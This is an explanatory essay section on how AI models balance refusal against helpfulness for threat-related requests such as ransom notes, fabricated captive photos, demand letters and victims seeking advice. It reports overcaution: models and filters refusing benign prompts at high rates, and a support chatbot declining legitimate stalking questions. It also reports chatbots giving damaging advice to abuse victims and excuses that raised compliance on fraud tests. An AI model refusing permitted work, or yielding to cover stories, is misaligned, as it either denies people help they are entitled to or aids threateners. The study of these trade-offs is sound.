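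Models also refuse harmless requests, though how often depends on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that sound unsafe. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused between 15% and 45%. These tests are meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users should see fewer of them. But when a victim pastes a death threat into a chat and asks about it, the message is harmless but looks harmful, like the prompts in these tests.

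Some refusals come from a filter rather than the model, so improving the model's judgement would not prevent them. In the same study, a filter blocked 794 prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, which accounted for half of its refusals. About two-thirds of the blocked prompts came from sets that outside researchers had labelled benign.

A high refusal rate isn't evidence of good judgement either. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They scored how well each model separated risky prompts from benign ones with Youden's *J*, which here is the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets a *J* of zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower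 than earlier versions and was no better at catching the risky prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to threats, although these biology scores should not be carried over. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests for altered photos and that 100 come from threateners. Answering a threatener does $1,000 of expected harm (*u* × *H*), and refusing an honest user costs $5. A policy that refuses 90% of both groups prevents $90,000 of harm and costs honest users $44,550, for a net benefit of $45,450. A policy that refuses 80% of threateners and 5% of honest users prevents $80,000 of harm and costs honest users $2,475, for a net benefit of $77,525. The second policy also refuses only 575 requests, compared with 9,000 under the first.

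### Training exercises, journalism and demand letters

A company's security team might ask a model for a fake call from a kidnapped executive to train its staff. The request has a real target, a demand and false evidence, so it looks like the worst kind of threat. The team's explanation does little to lower *m*, because *m* covers everyone who gives that explanation, including liars. In the fraud tests, models helped more when given certain excuses, including a security presentation.

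Evidence that a liar can't easily produce, such as a verified company account and recorded consent from the executive, is more useful. Suppose *u* is 0.2, *H* is $5,000 and the exercise is worth $100 to an honest team. If one in five people with this story is lying, the expected harm from helping is $200 and the expected loss from refusing is $80, so the model should refuse. If verification cuts the liars to one in 200, the expected harm falls to $5 and the model should help. Even then, the team should tell staff about the exercise beforehand, because an employee who believes a colleague is about to die feels the same fear whether the caller is a criminal or her own employer.

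A journalist reconstructing a fake kidnapping call needs the audience to understand the call but doesn't need anyone to believe it is happening. A model can help with the timeline, the script and the questions for the police. Refusing to clone the real daughter's voice without her permission does little to hinder the journalist, because the broadcast can use an actor's voice and a clear label. If the daughter agrees to the cloning, the request is much closer to the training exercise done with consent.

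Even a lawful demand letter counts as a threat. A builder might write that he will go to court unless a client pays within 14 days. The letter names a real person, and the builder may well ask the model to make it firmer. But if the client owes the money, getting them to pay isn't a harm, so *H* is close to zero for most of these requests and the model should help.

When a builder asks for a letter demanding payment from a client, the threatened consequence is a better guide to whether a model should refuse than the letter's tone. A model can write a letter threatening court action, which is a normal way to settle a debt, and decline to include a threat to tell the client's wife about his affair, which has nothing to do with the debt. It should also check that the builder intends to sue and has some basis for the claim, since a false legal threat can frighten someone into paying money they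 don't owe. The model can't verify his answers, but an honest builder can give them with little effort.

### People who have received a threat

A parent might paste in a ransom message and ask whether it is real. Her prompt would then contain a real target, a demand and perhaps false evidence of harm. A filter that checked only for these signals would block her, although helping her is one of the most valuable things a model could do about threats. If the model refused because of the topic, she would have only the threatener's account to go on.

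Here *V* is a reduction in harm. Suppose that 30% of parents would pay a bluffing caller $5,000, and that good advice on checking the story would lower this to 10%. Answering an honest request then prevents an average loss of $1,000. Suppose also that 8% of the people who ask are threateners, as in the stalking forum, and that the answer raises their chance of success by one percentage point. The expected harm from answering is 0.08 × 0.01 × $5,000, or $4, while the expected loss from refusing is 0.92 × $1,000, or $920.

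The model can help her check whether the call is real, but it shouldn't simply tell her that it's fake. It may be wrong, and a parent who ignores a real kidnapping could lose far more than $5,000. The FBI advises people to try to reach the relative before considering any payment, to agree on a family code word in advance, and to save a screenshot of any supposed proof-of-life photo, which may disappear. If the relative doesn't answer, the model can suggest other people who might know where the relative is, and tell the parent to have someone else call the police while she stays on the line.

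NCMEC advises children facing sextortion to get help before deciding whether to pay or comply, and warns that cooperating rarely stops the blackmail. A model can pass on this advice and explain how to ask for the images to be taken down. Since the child may still be afraid of exposure, the model should also encourage them to tell a trusted adult.

An abused partner may instead ask what a message such as "you know what you need to do" means. The model can't tell from the words alone, and she knows more about the sender than it does. It can ask what happened after earlier messages like this one, lay out the possible meanings and treat her fear as evidence. It shouldn't reassure her just because the message sounds mild. A domestic violence advocate could then help her plan for her safety.

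Bad advice can endanger a domestic violence victim. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) sets out a seven-point scale for how likely advice is to harm a particular user, and one example of the highest score is telling a victim to confront the abuser alone. Tabassum and her co-authors put 50 victims' questions to five chatbots in September 2025 and found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the answers. Three of the chatbots suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact. Changing a password or removing a tracker can also alert an abuser or destroy evidence. The researchers recommend giving advice in stages, starting with steps the victim can reverse.

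An earlier expert review was harsher. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, judged 86% of 268 answers from four chatbots to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. The chatbots recommended VPNs, which hide a user's internet address, for problems a VPN can't solve, such as spyware. Many answers also didn't warn that making a change might provoke the abuser. The general-purpose models in that review, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now well out of date.

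These error rates don't justify refusing, because someone who gets no answer will probably look elsewhere. Tabassum and her co-authors also found damaging guidance in 17.3% of the relevant web pages and 13.3% of the relevant Reddit threads they checked. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the chatbot figure, which covers every answer, relevant or not. Building a specialist chatbot doesn't solve the problem either. HopeChat, which supports victims of domestic violence, declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't mention domestic violence. Ruth and Aimee, two other support chatbots in the expert review, answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers.

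An abuser could pose as a target, paste in a message he wrote and ask how serious it sounds. The model can limit the help he gets by focusing on what a recipient could do next and declining to score the wording or suggest changes. A real target loses almost nothing when the model responds this way.

### Partial answers

A model can give partial help instead of refusing outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. During training, each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward was the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer therefore got no reward, however helpful it was, but a refusal that offered a useful alternative could still get one.

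For requests about wrongdoing, OpenAI also changed its central test from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions to whether the answer would be "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The new test is close to asking about *u*. A clearly stated wish to hurt someone still leads to a refusal, even if the information is harmless. In controlled experiments, the new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer, and models did about as well as before on openly malicious ones.

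The safety of a partial answer seems to depend on what kind it is. In the study by Uppaal and her co-authors, graders judged 58% of answers unsafe when models discussed the original risky topic in general terms, compared with 52% when models answered the original request directly. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% were judged unsafe. These results suggest that removing details isn't enough to make an answer safe. They don't show that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous, since models may have chosen vague answers for the riskiest requests.

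For threats, a safer task is often easy to find. The model can replace the real woman in a ransom note with an invented one, or a fake photo of a captive with a picture of a consenting actor. If someone wants to frighten a former partner into returning belongings, the model can help write a calm request and explain how small claims courts work. These substitutes give honest users most of what they need and are of little use to someone who wants a particular person to believe a lie.

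When a model must refuse, its wording can still help. *PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes a clear but supportive refusal, a short step to calm the situation, a referral and a brief supportive closing. For requests about violence, its refusals stress responsibility to others and ways to avoid escalation. However, in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, users found generic suggestions to seek help dismissive. One clinician said a bare crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". A target of threats who gets that impression may not ask anyone else for help.

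### Leaving credibility to other safeguards

Refusals depend on judging intent, which models do unreliably, so there is a reasonable case for relying on safeguards that apply after the model responds. A developer could let models help with most text and images, then mark the output, watch for abusive accounts, make reporting easier and teach the public to check. Some of these measures would also protect people from threats made without AI.

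*Provenance marks* are signals in a file that show where it came from, such as a hidden watermark identifying an AI-made image. They could lower *u* if a target's phone checked for them automatically. A parent on a call with a supposed kidnapper is unlikely to run a check herself, and a missing mark doesn't show that the file is genuine, because the threatener may have used a tool that doesn't add one. A mark also gives little protection to a woman threatened with a fake nude, because people who see the image may not fully discount it even when it carries a warning.

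Account-level review can find patterns that no single request contains. A user who requests one ransom note could be a novelist, but that is unlikely if they request 200 notes addressed to different named people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) argues for examining whole conversations in this way to catch romance scams, for example by looking for intimacy that grows quickly and is followed by talk of money. But an account's history can mislead. *Social Priors* (2026) offers a way to test this by placing five earlier requests from a fictional user before an ambiguous one, and varying whether their purposes are helpful or exploitative while keeping the tasks the same. An evaluator could use this method to see whether a crime writer's history makes a model refuse her when she later asks for help responding to a real threat.

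Having staff review conversations also has drawbacks. The people who discuss threats most with a chatbot may be victims, and they could stop if they thought staff were reading their messages. Review that relies on spotting a pattern will come too late to stop a threatener who needs only one picture.

Targets can report a threat only after they receive it, and many never do. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) cites a study in which volunteers struggled to describe image-based sexual abuse even when they were only pretending to report it. A model could help by turning a frightened person's account into a dated list of events. Young people do use reporting routes they know about. Of the public sextortion reports whose source NCMEC knew, 94% came from the child or a parent, mostly the child.

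Public advice costs little and works against human impersonators as well as voice clones. A family code word can defeat a perfect copy of a daughter's voice if the parents remember to ask for it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* recommends tools that let people challenge whoever they are talking to, because scammers can easily get round rules requiring an AI to identify itself. But advice has to reach nearly everyone before cheap fakes become unprofitable, and it can't remove the danger for someone when the person threatening them really has the picture.

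These safeguards are a good reason to answer most requests for text, where *u* is small and honest uses are common. They are a weaker reason to answer requests for fabricated proof about a real person. By the time a mark, a review or a code word could help, the target may already have spent an hour believing that her daughter was going to die. Refusing such a request does little harm to honest users, and the later safeguards still apply to threats made with other tools.

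### Freely available models

Critics of refusal can point out that a threatener refused by one model will use another. Lyu and her co-authors make this point about the four chatbots that almost never refused. This objection is a claim about *u*. If another tool would produce an equally convincing picture with no extra effort, the first model adds nothing to the threat, so its refusal prevents nothing.

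People who want to make a threat may often be able to get the text without the model's help. In the fraud tests, when requests came with a harmless excuse, a small free model without safety training had a predicted actionability score of 3.26 out of 6, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of 3 means a working draft that still needs improvement. A threatener can therefore get a usable draft for free, and many could write one themselves, which is another reason to help a novelist who asks for a threat for a story.

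For the captive photo, whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how many people switch to another tool. If 90% of the threateners a model refuses would get an equally good picture elsewhere, refusing prevents a tenth as much harm. The effective *u* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the harm prevented falls from $300 to $30 per request, which is still well above the $3.50 lost by refusing. At 99%, the harm prevented is $3 and refusing is no longer worthwhile. An organised gang will probably switch, but a teenager who is angry with a classmate may give up if the app on his phone refuses.

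Honest users can switch too, which reduces the loss from refusing. If 90% of them also found a good substitute, the expected loss would fall from $3.50 to 35 cents. Refusal would then do less good and less damage, in the same proportion as before. The objection is therefore strongest where threateners switch more readily than honest users, which could easily happen if the alternatives are hard to install or come from disreputable websites.

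A single developer's *u* can also give the wrong answer for an industry. If ten services make equally good fake photos, each can correctly say that its own refusal would change little, because the other nine would still comply. But if all ten follow this reasoning, every threatener gets a photo, even though refusal by all ten would have prevented most of the harm. Lyu and her co-authors therefore call for common minimum standards across providers. A regulator considering such a standard should use the combined *u* of all the services it would cover, which may be close to the original 0.2, and leave out models that people have already downloaded, since a new rule can't make those refuse.
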